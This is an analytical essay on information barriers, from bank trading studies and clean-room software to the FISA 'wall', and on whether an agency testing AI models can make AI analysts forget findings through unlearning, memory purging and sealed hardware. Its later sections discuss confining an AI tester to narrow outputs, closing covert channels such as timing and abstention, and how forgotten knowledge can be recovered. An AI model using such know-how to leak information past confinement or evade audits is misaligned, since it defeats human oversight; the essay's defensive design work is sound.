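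Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, studied investors who hold parts of large company loans as well as shares. A borrower that wants to renegotiate a loan usually explains its finances to all the lenders in a private conference call. Investors who had taken part in a renegotiation then traded the same company's shares and outperformed other investors by about 5.4% a year. According to Ivashina and Sun's 2007 draft, such investors relied on written procedures, a softer barrier than the physical separation inside banks.

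Both studies inferred trading from fairly coarse data. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) matched individual trades that German-licensed banks report to the financial regulator with the central bank's register of loans. It analysed about 168 million trades made around 39,994 company events, such as profit warnings and takeovers.

To profit from company news, a bank has to trade in the right direction both before and after it. Random guessing would get both trades right 25% of the time, and the banks did so 25.7% of the time, so overall they could barely predict the news. But when the company was their borrower and unscheduled news moved its share price by more than 2%, their chance of getting both trades right rose by 6.2 percentage points. The extra profit from trading borrowers' shares was roughly €400,000 per borrower each quarter, and these banks had 11 such borrowers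 on average.

Haselmann and colleagues rule out industry expertise as the explanation, although a bank that lends to a car maker probably does know the car industry well. The advantage existed only while the lending relationship lasted, and expertise would not disappear as soon as a client left. When a borrower and a company the bank had never lent to were involved in a joint event, such as a merger, the bank also traded well in the other company's shares, but it did not do so around that company's other news.

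The trades also look as though some people were trying to avoid detection. Banks built up these positions through many small purchases instead of a few large ones. The pattern disappeared for events that moved the share price by more than 10%, the kind regulators are most likely to investigate.

Some of the information may have crossed the barrier without anyone telling a trader a secret. Banking rules require a central risk department above the barrier that sees both loans and trades. If it learns that a borrower is about to announce good news while the trading desk is betting against that borrower, it cannot tell the traders why this is a problem, but it can tighten their limits, and an alert trader may guess the reason. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks were more likely to close such positions before the news, although a direct tip would produce the same pattern.

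Not every study finds leaks. In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little evidence in broker-level records that investment banks' clients traded on secrets from the banks' other business. They conclude that institutions are reluctant to use inside information in traceable ways. Like the German banks' small trades, this suggests that people behave differently when they expect an outsider to look.

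The sceptic will find a study of the currency market hardest to answer. In *China Walls*, Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024) analysed 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024. They found days when a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, which suggests it had valuable information, and checked which funds traded more than usual that day.

- Independent funds that were regular clients of the dealer raised their trading volume by 0.76 standard deviations compared with unrelated funds. The comparison left out clients who traded with the dealer itself that day, so the likely explanation is that the dealer shared information with them.
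- Funds that belonged to the same group as the dealer, but were behind a barrier, showed no detectable increase.
- When a fund made the large trade, other funds in its group, which had no barrier between them, raised their volume by 1.80 standard deviations.

Companies in the same group therefore shared information readily where they were allowed to, but apparently not across a barrier. For leaks from dealers to funds behind a barrier, however, the estimates rule out only increases above 0.53 standard deviations, so a leak two-thirds as strong as the one to regular clients might have gone unnoticed. The test for leaks from funds to dealers was more precise and would have detected a leak about half as strong as the one between regular trading partners.

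Lee and colleagues describe strict barriers, with separate entrances, soundproof walls and recorded communications. US regulators can also punish a firm for having a weak barrier without showing that anyone misused a secret. The two studies can both be right, because the German data concern lending rather than currency dealing and cover 2012 to 2017, when the US was still phasing in some of its reforms. The studies suggest that regulators achieve more by punishing weak barriers, which they can inspect, than by waiting for proof that somebody used a secret.

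Such proof is hard to get. *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers* (Tuch, 2014) attributes the failure of barriers to weak market discipline and this lack of evidence, and proposes that regulators use statistics to rule out skill and coincidence. Even an auditor who knew exactly how often a bank without secrets would trade in the right direction would need about 400 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one in the German data, at the usual 5% significance level. Banks trade around thousands of announcements, but an offensive cyber unit probably carries out far fewer comparable operations.

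### Clean rooms in software design

In the early 1980s, companies that wanted to sell computers compatible with IBM's needed a BIOS, the built-in program that starts a computer and connects its software to its hardware. It had to behave like IBM's BIOS without copying the code. IBM had printed that code in a reference manual, so many experienced programmers had already read it.

Phoenix Technologies used a clean room, an information barrier between two teams, to write a BIOS compatible with the IBM PC's. The first team studied IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. Programmers who had never read IBM's manual then wrote new code from the specification. Phoenix chose programmers who knew a Texas Instruments processor rather than the Intel chip in IBM's machine, and kept a record of what passed between the teams. The BIOS was on the market by May 1984. According to History of Information's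 *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, Phoenix used the clean room to defend itself against the copyright lawsuits it expected from IBM.

NEC, a Japanese chip maker, used a clean room to produce evidence for a trial. Intel had accused it of copying the microcode, or lowest-level instructions, of the 8086 and 8088 processors. An NEC engineer had studied Intel's microcode, so the company couldn't claim ignorance as Phoenix could. For the clean-room experiment, a different engineer received the hardware but neither company's microcode, and wrote his own. Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences. If someone who had never seen Intel's code wrote much the same thing, the similarities between NEC's and Intel's code might come from the hardware rather than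 from copying.

Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that copyright protects microcode, but that Intel had failed to prove infringement. According to Smarter MSP, a trade site, the court found the clean-room evidence persuasive. Tech Monitor reported that Intel had also forfeited its copyrights by allowing chips to be sold without a copyright notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reported that the ruling came about four and a half years after Intel first complained.

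The experiment offers a way to test whether someone used forbidden knowledge. NEC found a real person who lacked that knowledge, like the planner Tschantz and his co-authors imagine.

Clean rooms show that information barriers between people can work. At Phoenix, one team studied IBM's code and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote its own program from that specification without seeing the code. The company could document that separation. A barrier inside a security agency would be harder to maintain. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so the first team could pass on everything the second needed. If the first team had studied a model's weaknesses and the second had wanted to attack similar models, the specification would have revealed the knowledge the barrier was meant to withhold.

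### The wall between intelligence officers and prosecutors

The US government once built a barrier to enforce a purpose limit. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 made it easier to wiretap suspected spies and terrorists than ordinary suspects, as long as "the purpose" was to obtain foreign intelligence. Congress did not want the police to use this to get around the stricter rules for criminal cases. Sales (2010), in *Share and Share Alike*, explains that courts and officials relaxed the test over the years to require only that foreign intelligence be the "primary purpose".

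Nobody could see which purpose came first in an investigator's mind, but the Justice Department could control whom he talked to. In 1995 it issued procedures that limited contact between the FBI's intelligence officers and criminal prosecutors, a barrier people called "the wall."

In May 2002 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves these wiretaps, described breaches of the wall that the government had admitted. In September 2000 the government told the court of errors in about 75 applications connected with major terrorist attacks. Some affidavits had misdescribed how separate the intelligence and criminal investigations were, and agents had passed on wiretap information without permission. In March 2001 the government reported false statements in another series of applications. These had described a wall between two squads of agents, but all the agents were on one squad,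 and a single supervisor in charge of both investigations did all the screening. The court barred one FBI agent from submitting affidavits. It had approved the applications without being able to check what they said about the wall, and learned of the problems only when the government reported them.

Other officials applied the wall too strictly. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that officials had misunderstood and misapplied the 1995 procedures almost from the start. In August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who two weeks later helped hijack one of the planes in the September 11 attacks. A criminal investigator in New York asked to join the search but was told he was not allowed to because of the wall. The commission concluded that he could legally have taken part.

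Staff had much more to fear from sharing too much information than from sharing too little. Sales quotes an FBI supervisor who warned in the 1990s that sharing information could be a "career stopper". The wall did not cause every failure to share, though. The CIA also failed to tell other agencies that an al-Qaeda member had entered the United States. Sales argues that agencies hoard information even without legal barriers, because sharing it can reduce their influence and independence.

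After the attacks, Congress changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose". The surveillance court tried to keep part of the wall, but an appeals court overruled it in November 2002 (*In re Sealed Case*). The judges held that even the original law had not required the government to separate intelligence from prosecution in this way.

An AI developer that asks for a barrier should expect the same two kinds of error. If the rules are vague and the penalties for breaking them are severe, defenders may stop telling each other about weaknesses they are free to discuss. The agreement should therefore specify what may cross the barrier as well as what may not.

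### Checking the action instead of the mind

An agency can also let people learn a finding and then check the operations they propose. This is called mediation, and it can apply to knowledge because the checker examines the operation rather than the thought behind it.

Intelligence agencies already require approval before anyone acts on some secrets. British officials call this "action on". Someone who receives a report based on intercepted messages must ask the agency that issued it before doing anything that could reveal the source. A similar requirement could protect a purpose limit. Before attacking a system, an offensive team would have to tell a reviewer which weakness it meant to use, and the reviewer would compare it with a list of restricted findings.

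In the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several departments decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw that an agency has discovered or keep it secret for intelligence or military use. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how valuable the undisclosed flaws were, or whether the NSA used any of the others before disclosing them.

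The process has gaps for AI testing. Its charter, published in 2017, covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and lets agreements with private companies restrict what the government discloses. If a developer already knows about a weakness in its own model, the government has nothing to tell it. The case is harder when an analyst realises that a second company's model probably has the same weakness, because she has no specific flaw to submit, only a good guess about where to find one. The government could extend the process to cover such guesses once a team wants to act on them.

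A provenance record for each offensive tool would give reviewers more evidence, especially if it listed the restricted findings that team members had read. A reviewer would refuse to approve a tool without a complete record. Phoenix's record of contacts between its teams served the same purpose for its BIOS.

An insider can try to defeat all of this with parallel construction, which means creating an apparently independent origin for the idea. During the Second World War, when British forces located an enemy convoy from decoded messages, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen near it before they attacked. The enemy blamed the aircraft, which kept the codebreaking secret. Similarly, an analyst could run a broad search that she already knows will find the weakness, and log the search truthfully.

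An agency can't rule out that an analyst will falsify records to hide his use of a finding, but it can make this harder and riskier. If someone outside the team holds a dated copy of its plan, the analyst can't rewrite the plan later. If the reviewer has a list of everyone who read the finding, he knows whose accounts to question. A false entry is also an offence in its own right, and a single email or an honest colleague can prove it.

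The reviewer can also repeat NEC's experiment. Suppose the analyst claims that any competent team would have had at least a 60% chance of finding the weakness in a month. The reviewer gives the same target and the same month to five teams that have never seen the finding. If she is right, the chance that all five fail is at most

0.4⁵ = 1%.

Five failures would therefore count heavily against her. If three of the five teams succeed, her story is plausible, although she may still have used the finding. The experiment is expensive, and every team that succeeds also learns the weakness, so an agency could justify it only for its most serious suspicions.

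Checks on actions also miss choices that nobody treats as actions, such as what to read. A team needs approval to break into a network, but probably not to spend a week reading about one. Barriers work better at that earlier stage, because a team that has never met anyone who knows the finding has no hint to guide its reading.

### When a barrier holds

These cases suggest four conditions for an enforceable barrier. People must be separated before anyone learns the secret. The channels between them must be few and in writing, so that a reviewer can read what crossed. An outsider must be able to observe the outcome, and someone harmed by a breach must be able to complain.

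| Condition | Clean rooms | Currency dealers | German banks | Intelligence wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation before exposure | Yes, at Phoenix | Yes | Only partly, because risk managers see both sides | Not always, since some agents shared a squad |
| Few written channels | One specification | Recorded communications | Formal barriers, with possible leaks through conversation and trading limits | Formal procedures, which staff misunderstood |
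| Observable outcome | The finished code | Trades | Trades | Rarely, because wiretaps are secret |
| Someone able to complain | IBM or Intel | A regulator | A regulator, but seldom the other party to a trade | Seldom, because most targets never find out |

Four cases are too few to show that every condition is essential. The case of the currency dealers suggests that the last condition is too narrow. Dealers and funds in the same group profit together from a breach, so neither will sue the other, yet their barriers seem to hold. A regulator that inspects the barriers can evidently take the injured party's place.

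A dual-mission agency could meet the first condition, but it would have to act before testing starts. It could choose a small team of testers, give them their own offices and log their access from the first day. The NSA would be working against its own structure, because a barrier between people does not work when the same person does both jobs. It would need to assign each of those people to one job.

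The testers could also send their findings to defenders only in written reports that a reviewer has cleared. These reports could go through the clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409, but the NSA takes part in it, so the order would need a rule about who at the agency reads them. Conversation is harder to control. Massa and Rehman's result about nearby funds is a reason to put the testers in a different building from the attackers, and the record of the intelligence wall is a reason to tell the testers plainly what they may discuss.

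The agency does badly on the third condition because outsiders do not see most cyber operations, whereas they can see a currency trade or buy a chip. A victim who discovers an operation may not know who did it or how. An inspector general could compare the weakness used in an attack with the findings from a test, but only if the agency kept provenance records and could not choose which ones the inspector saw.

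It is furthest from meeting the fourth condition. The developer would seldom learn of a breach or be able to sue over it. The foreign government whose network the agency broke into can protest, but it has no interest in whether the attackers obeyed an agreement with an American company. The most promising substitute, taken from currency trading, is an inspector who can penalise the agency for a weak barrier without having to show that anyone misused a finding, but no published document gives anyone that job.

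Even if all four conditions were met lower down, the two sides would still share a director. The NSA's director decides which AI models the order covers and also commands US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyber operations. Like a bank's risk managers, he can keep every finding to himself and still reveal something through his decisions. If he has read the test results and then gives extra staff to one of eight equally plausible targets, that choice can convey three bits of information, enough to tell the attackers which target is weakest.

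The director could leave the choice of targets to a deputy who has not read the findings, and receive only a summary of how many weaknesses the testers found and how serious they were. That would be awkward, because he answers for both missions and would sometimes have to approve an operation without knowing what his testers know about the target. The alternative may be worse, as the FBI's single squad showed. A developer negotiating a barrier should ask who is the most junior person in charge of both the testers and the attackers. There is hardly a barrier if that person is a team leader, whereas if it is the director, a few decisions a year need special handling.

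## AI analysts that can be made to forget

Agencies put barriers between people because they cannot delete what a person knows. This is the argument's fourth premise, and it may not hold when the analyst is an AI system. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that carries out long tasks with software tools, replaces the analyst in the invented example and discovers the same class of weakness. Whether the agency can make the agent forget the finding depends on where in the system it is stored.

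### Context, memory and weights

A language model's context is the text it works on during one session, including its instructions, the files it has opened and what it has written so far. When the session ends, this text is lost unless the surrounding software saves it. Whatever the software saves, such as notes, summaries and logs, is the system's memory. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not, so an agent could test another company's model for three months and have the same weights at the end.

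| Where the finding is | Can the agency locate it? | Can the agency delete it and nothing else? | Can an outsider check the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Yes | Yes, by ending the session | Yes, if the software saves nothing |
| Memory and logs | Yes, if it keeps track of summaries and copies | Yes | Partly, by searching the stores that the agency declares |
| Weights | No | Not reliably | Only by testing the model, which can miss what remains |

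The fourth premise is false for context and memory, because both are records. It is true of a single finding in a model's weights but not of the model as a whole, because an agency can delete all the weights or go back to a version it saved before the training. The agency then loses everything useful the model has learned since.

Deleting the original record of a finding may not make an AI analyst forget it, because summaries can still contain it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a system that stored both raw conversations and summaries of them. Researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories, deleted the raw entries, and then tried to recover the secrets. In the worst case, measured leakage was still 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another, where 0 means that no secret came back word for word. Rewriting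 the summaries roughly halved the leakage, and purging everything derived from the secrets reduced it to zero. The agency therefore needs a list of what the software has derived from each finding. It can keep such a list because the software writes every summary, whereas nobody can list what a human analyst has inferred.

An auditor can also run an experiment on an AI agent that nobody can run on a person. The auditor starts the agent many times from the same state, with the finding in its memory in half of the runs and without it in the others. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar comparison, in which someone replays a system's history without the item it was supposed to forget. Suppose the agent picks a certain target in 80 of 100 runs with the finding and in 20 of 100 without it. At least three-quarters of its choices of that target in the first group then depended on the finding. This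 doesn't show whether any particular choice did, but it is much better evidence than an analyst's sincere denial. The agency has to keep the exact version of the model and its tools so that the auditor can run the test.

### Rules for models that have learned a secret

An agency might want to train a model on its testers' reports, since that could make the model a better tester. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that US intelligence law has no workable rules for such a model. Executive Order 12333 (1981) and its guidelines govern what agencies may collect, keep and share, especially about Americans. They treat information as separate items that someone can tag, search for and delete.

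In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance that applied these rules to large AI models. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" the model's training data if the agency cannot access the data in their original form. But an agency that further trains a model on information the guidelines cover must follow the rules for using, querying, keeping and sharing that information.

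Feldman shows how these rules fail, using the Defense Department's version. The department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for up to five years. If one of a million training documents reaches its deletion date, the department may have to discard the whole model, because it has no reliable way to remove that document's influence. The sharing rules could require every user of the model to have permission to see all the training documents, and the department cannot share part of a model the way it can share some files and not others. Analysts must also justify each database query in writing. The guidance suggests that they may have to do the same for each prompt, although a prompt does not retrieve a document.

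Feldman wants the law to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it, and to regulate what a model's users can see rather than what shaped its weights. Agencies would face lighter rules for models they could show don't reveal personal information. This makes sense for privacy, where the main harm comes from somebody reading about an identifiable American, but it would do little for a purpose limit. A model trained on the finding about task structure might never output it, and pass every test for leaks, yet still give an offensive team the right first move. That would be derivative use, which a filter for restricted text would miss.

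An agency can also leave the documents in a database and let the model look them up as needed. The model's weights do not change, so the old rules for data still apply. Feldman considers this a poor substitute for training, because it can be slower and may perform less well on specialised work. But it is the better design for enforcing a purpose limit, since a system can log or refuse each lookup.

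If an agency does train a model on restricted findings, it could attach the purpose limit to the model itself. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose this for European law. They imagine a hospital that trains a model to recognise depression from a person's voice, using recordings of psychiatric patients. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which uses it to assess people who call about a policy. No patient's record has left the hospital, and if the model contains only anonymous data, the General Data Protection Regulation does not restrict the sale.

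Under their proposal, people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes its training data was collected for. Anyone who trained a model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were. Developers would have to register a model with a supervisory authority if its reuse could be dangerous. The insurer could not evade the rule by building the hospital's model into a larger one.

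Under the same rule, an agency could let only defenders use a model trained on defensive findings. This is easier to enforce than a limit on a person who has read the same findings, because a model is a file. The agency can keep it on one network, log its use, and prevent its use for other work. The limit does not bind the people who read the model's answers, and it weakens if someone trains another model on those answers without recording where they came from. A secret agency would also need a supervisor with the right clearance.

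### Taking knowledge out of weights

In machine unlearning, researchers try to make a trained model behave as though it had never been trained on certain material. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that material, but this is often too expensive. Most instead adjust the existing weights until the model does badly on the unwanted topic and still does well on others.

Making a model forget can change its behaviour a great deal. In one experiment that Xu and colleagues review, researchers tried to remove a model's ability to use a fifth of the software tools it had learned. Its score with those tools fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the others barely changed, from 73.1 to 73.3. Another method reduced a model's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity to 35.1%, where guessing would give about 25%. That model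 kept at least 95% of its score on a general test.

A model with a low score may still have the knowledge. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, a study of models that handle both text and images, warns that further training may only change how a model retrieves knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people can often recover what a model has supposedly forgotten, sometimes without training it again. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undid the existing safeguards against such recovery. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible but the methods are immature, and lists guaranteeing it as an unsolved problem.

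Even a successful deletion can be hard to recognise. Xu and colleagues describe a medical question-answering system from which researchers removed 100 items by deleting them from its memory and adjusting its weights. The system then retrieved none of the deleted items, but it still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. It may have worked out some of the answers from its general medical knowledge, and an auditor cannot easily tell those from answers it remembered. The same difficulty arises with a human analyst's later ideas.

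Leaving material out of training works better than removing it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For some models, they first filtered out documents containing terms associated with biological weapons. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9.4% of the documents, depending on the stage of training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. A more selective version of the filter needed less than 1% of the computing used for training.

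They then trained the filtered models on the missing subject to see how easily the models could learn it. The models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models in which researchers had suppressed knowledge after training. The filtered models also stayed ignorant of the subject after further training on unrelated text, which quickly undid one of the leading methods of suppressing knowledge after training.

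O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for anyone who can already run 100. They think good training material would be harder to get, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tested only small models, on one subject, mostly with multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might infer a missing finding from related material, as the analyst did from her three permitted reports.

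The filtered models could still answer questions about the missing subject when a relevant passage was in their context. This is a weakness if anyone can download the model, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could help a company that controls access. The company could keep sensitive material in a database and open it only to trusted users. An agency could similarly keep test findings out of training and let only defensive sessions search them. Both sides of the agency could then use the same model, but only the defenders' copy would have the findings in its context.

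### Inspecting a secret and then forgetting it

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox about selling information. A buyer cannot judge an idea without learning it, but once she has learned it, she no longer needs to pay. Legal agreements help only if the seller can prove misuse. AI testing raises a similar problem. An agency cannot judge how dangerous an unreleased model is without examining it, and may learn things the developer would rather it forgot.

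Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose that the buyer and seller of an idea each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, whose sealed hardware can prove to outsiders which program it runs. Inside, the seller's agent reveals the idea and the two agents negotiate a price. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller; otherwise, it erases the session.

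Suppose an invention is worth $100 with the buyer's investment but only $40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, a buyer who saw it could take it for nothing. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and has $40, and the buyer has nothing. A deal inside the sealed hardware creates an extra $60, which the agents split equally, so the inventor receives $70 and the buyer gains $30. In general, if an invention is worth *ω* with the investment and a fraction *α* of that without it, the price is

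*ω*(1 + *α*) / 2.

Under the paper's main theorem, if the agents serve their owners faithfully and the hardware is secure enough for a secret of this value, the inventor reveals everything and the buyer pays this price. This is the only equilibrium, or outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. The arrangement still works if the agents make moderate mistakes, because the buyer can cap its agent's budget and the inventor's agent can reject low offers.

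How secure the hardware must be depends on what the secret is worth to a thief. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that several hardware companies each hold an encrypted share of the secret, and that any *k* of them could steal it by working together. If *q* is the chance that someone catches them and *C* is the penalty, theft does not pay as long as

*ω* ≤ *k* × *q* × *C* / (1 − *q*).

In their example, any three of five companies can rebuild the secret, and the chance of detection is 4.4%. The arrangement can then protect a secret worth up to 0.138 times the penalty. They estimate the penalty at about $7.5 billion in lost business for each company, so the secret could be worth about $1 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. With a single company and their assumed detection chance of 0.5%, the same formula lowers the limit to about $38 million.

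In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study the general value of being able to promise to forget. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that the person took it. In their model, a player who forgets can no longer tell apart two situations she could previously distinguish. This resembles the simulated ignorance in Tschantz and his co-authors' definition, except that an agent that has erased a finding no longer knows it.

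Schlegel and Sun imagine giving the pill to a juror who has heard excluded evidence, and to generals who inspect each other's bases before negotiating and then forget what they saw. No such pill exists for people, but software in sealed hardware can forget in a similar way.

Forgetting can even benefit the one who forgets. In another of the paper's examples, a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer would pay up to some amount between $0 and $1 each day, and the shop considers every amount equally likely. If the shop can remember a purchase, it will charge more the next day. A customer who expects this is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shop earns an average of 45 cents over the two days, compared with 50 cents if it cannot remember. An agency might gain in the same way, because a developer has less reason to withhold information from a tester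 that can prove it will forget.

The developer would also need its own agent to speak freely inside the sealed hardware. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether ten language models would do so. Each model acted for an inventor and answered a potential investor's questions about one of ten inventions. Over 2,000 runs, another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

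| What the inventor's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| They were not sealed | 0.303 |
| They were sealed, with no proof | 0.445 |
| They were sealed, and a check confirmed it | 0.468 |
| They were sealed, but the check failed | 0.091 |

An unverified claim of security raised disclosure by nearly half, and verifying it added little on average, but the models differed widely. After a successful check, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o and two other models revealed less. All ten revealed less when the check failed. None of the models ran in sealed hardware, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results are a good reason not to leave the decision to the agent. The developer's own software could check the hardware's proof before sending in the secret, so a false claim in the agent's instructions would not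 matter.

### What twenty verdicts can reveal

Erasing the session protects only information that has not already left it. Suppose an AI tester examines an unreleased model inside sealed hardware and may send out only twenty yes-or-no verdicts. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so together they reveal at most 20 bits. If the tester could instead send out a report of 18,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, the report could carry up to 144,000 bits. English is repetitive, so the real content would be smaller, but the report could still describe a working attack and explain why it works.

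The limit holds whatever the tester intends, as long as the verdicts are the only output. This is close to confinement, because the hardware cannot pass on a long finding through so narrow a channel. The program has to close other channels too. If the tester may decline to answer, each verdict has three possible values, and twenty of them can carry almost 32 bits. The timing of a verdict can also carry information, so the program should release all twenty together at a fixed time. The limit must cover repeated tests, since twenty new verdicts a week would add up to 1,040 bits in a year.

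A small number of bits can still do harm. The answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, which might be enough to identify a weakness. Even one bit can matter if it confirms something important. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, confirming that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have saved competing programmes from unproductive lines of research. Verdicts about several models can also combine, as the analyst's three reports did.

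The choice of questions therefore matters as much as their number. The two sides should agree on the questions before the tester sees the model, and the questions should be about abilities rather than causes. An answer to "Did the model complete more than half of the intrusion tasks?" is much less useful to an attacker than an answer to "Does it fail on tasks with this structure?" Some official decisions need very little output, such as a single yes or no on whether a model counts as a covered frontier model.

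### Repairs, copies and the owner of the machine

Someone has to read more than the verdict to repair an unsafe model, but that person need not work at the agency. The sealed program could give the agency only the verdicts and encrypt the full report so that only the developer can read it. The developer's engineers can repair the model and, unlike the agency's staff, they don't work alongside an offensive unit. This works less well for weaknesses that also affect other companies' models, because someone must warn those companies. It also works less well for flaws that the model finds in the agency's own networks, because the agency's defenders must understand those flaws to fix them. Sealed testing is therefore better suited to measuring a model than to using it for defence.

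The hardware can prove that an approved program ran and erased its own data, but not that nobody copied the data earlier or by another route. To guard against hidden copies, both sides need to inspect the program, and the developer should encrypt the model before it leaves the company so that only that program can open it. Even then, these protections achieve little if the same agency also has ordinary access to the model for 30 days and can repeat the test with human analysts.

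The hardware itself may have flaws. Schlegel and Sun list several published attacks that extracted secrets from such hardware, along with measures that reduce the risk. A flaw discovered years later does less damage if the program erased the session, but an attack could expose anything still in the hardware at the time.

An agency that owns the machine is in the best position to break its seal, because it can keep the hardware for as long as it likes and employs people who are good at extracting secrets. The formula for a safe secret also depends on *C*, the penalty for breaking the seal. A cloud company that did so would lose customers, but an intelligence agency has no customers to lose. Unless a law or contract punishes the agency, *C* is close to zero, and the arrangement can protect only secrets of almost no value.

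The developer could host the hardware instead, but then the agency would have to trust the developer with its classified tests. The two could also use a machine that neither owns and split the key into three shares, one each for the agency, the developer and an inspector with the right clearance. If opening the data outside the approved program required all three shares, the agency could not do it alone without breaking the hardware. The inspector's share would help only if the agency could not order the inspector to hand it over.
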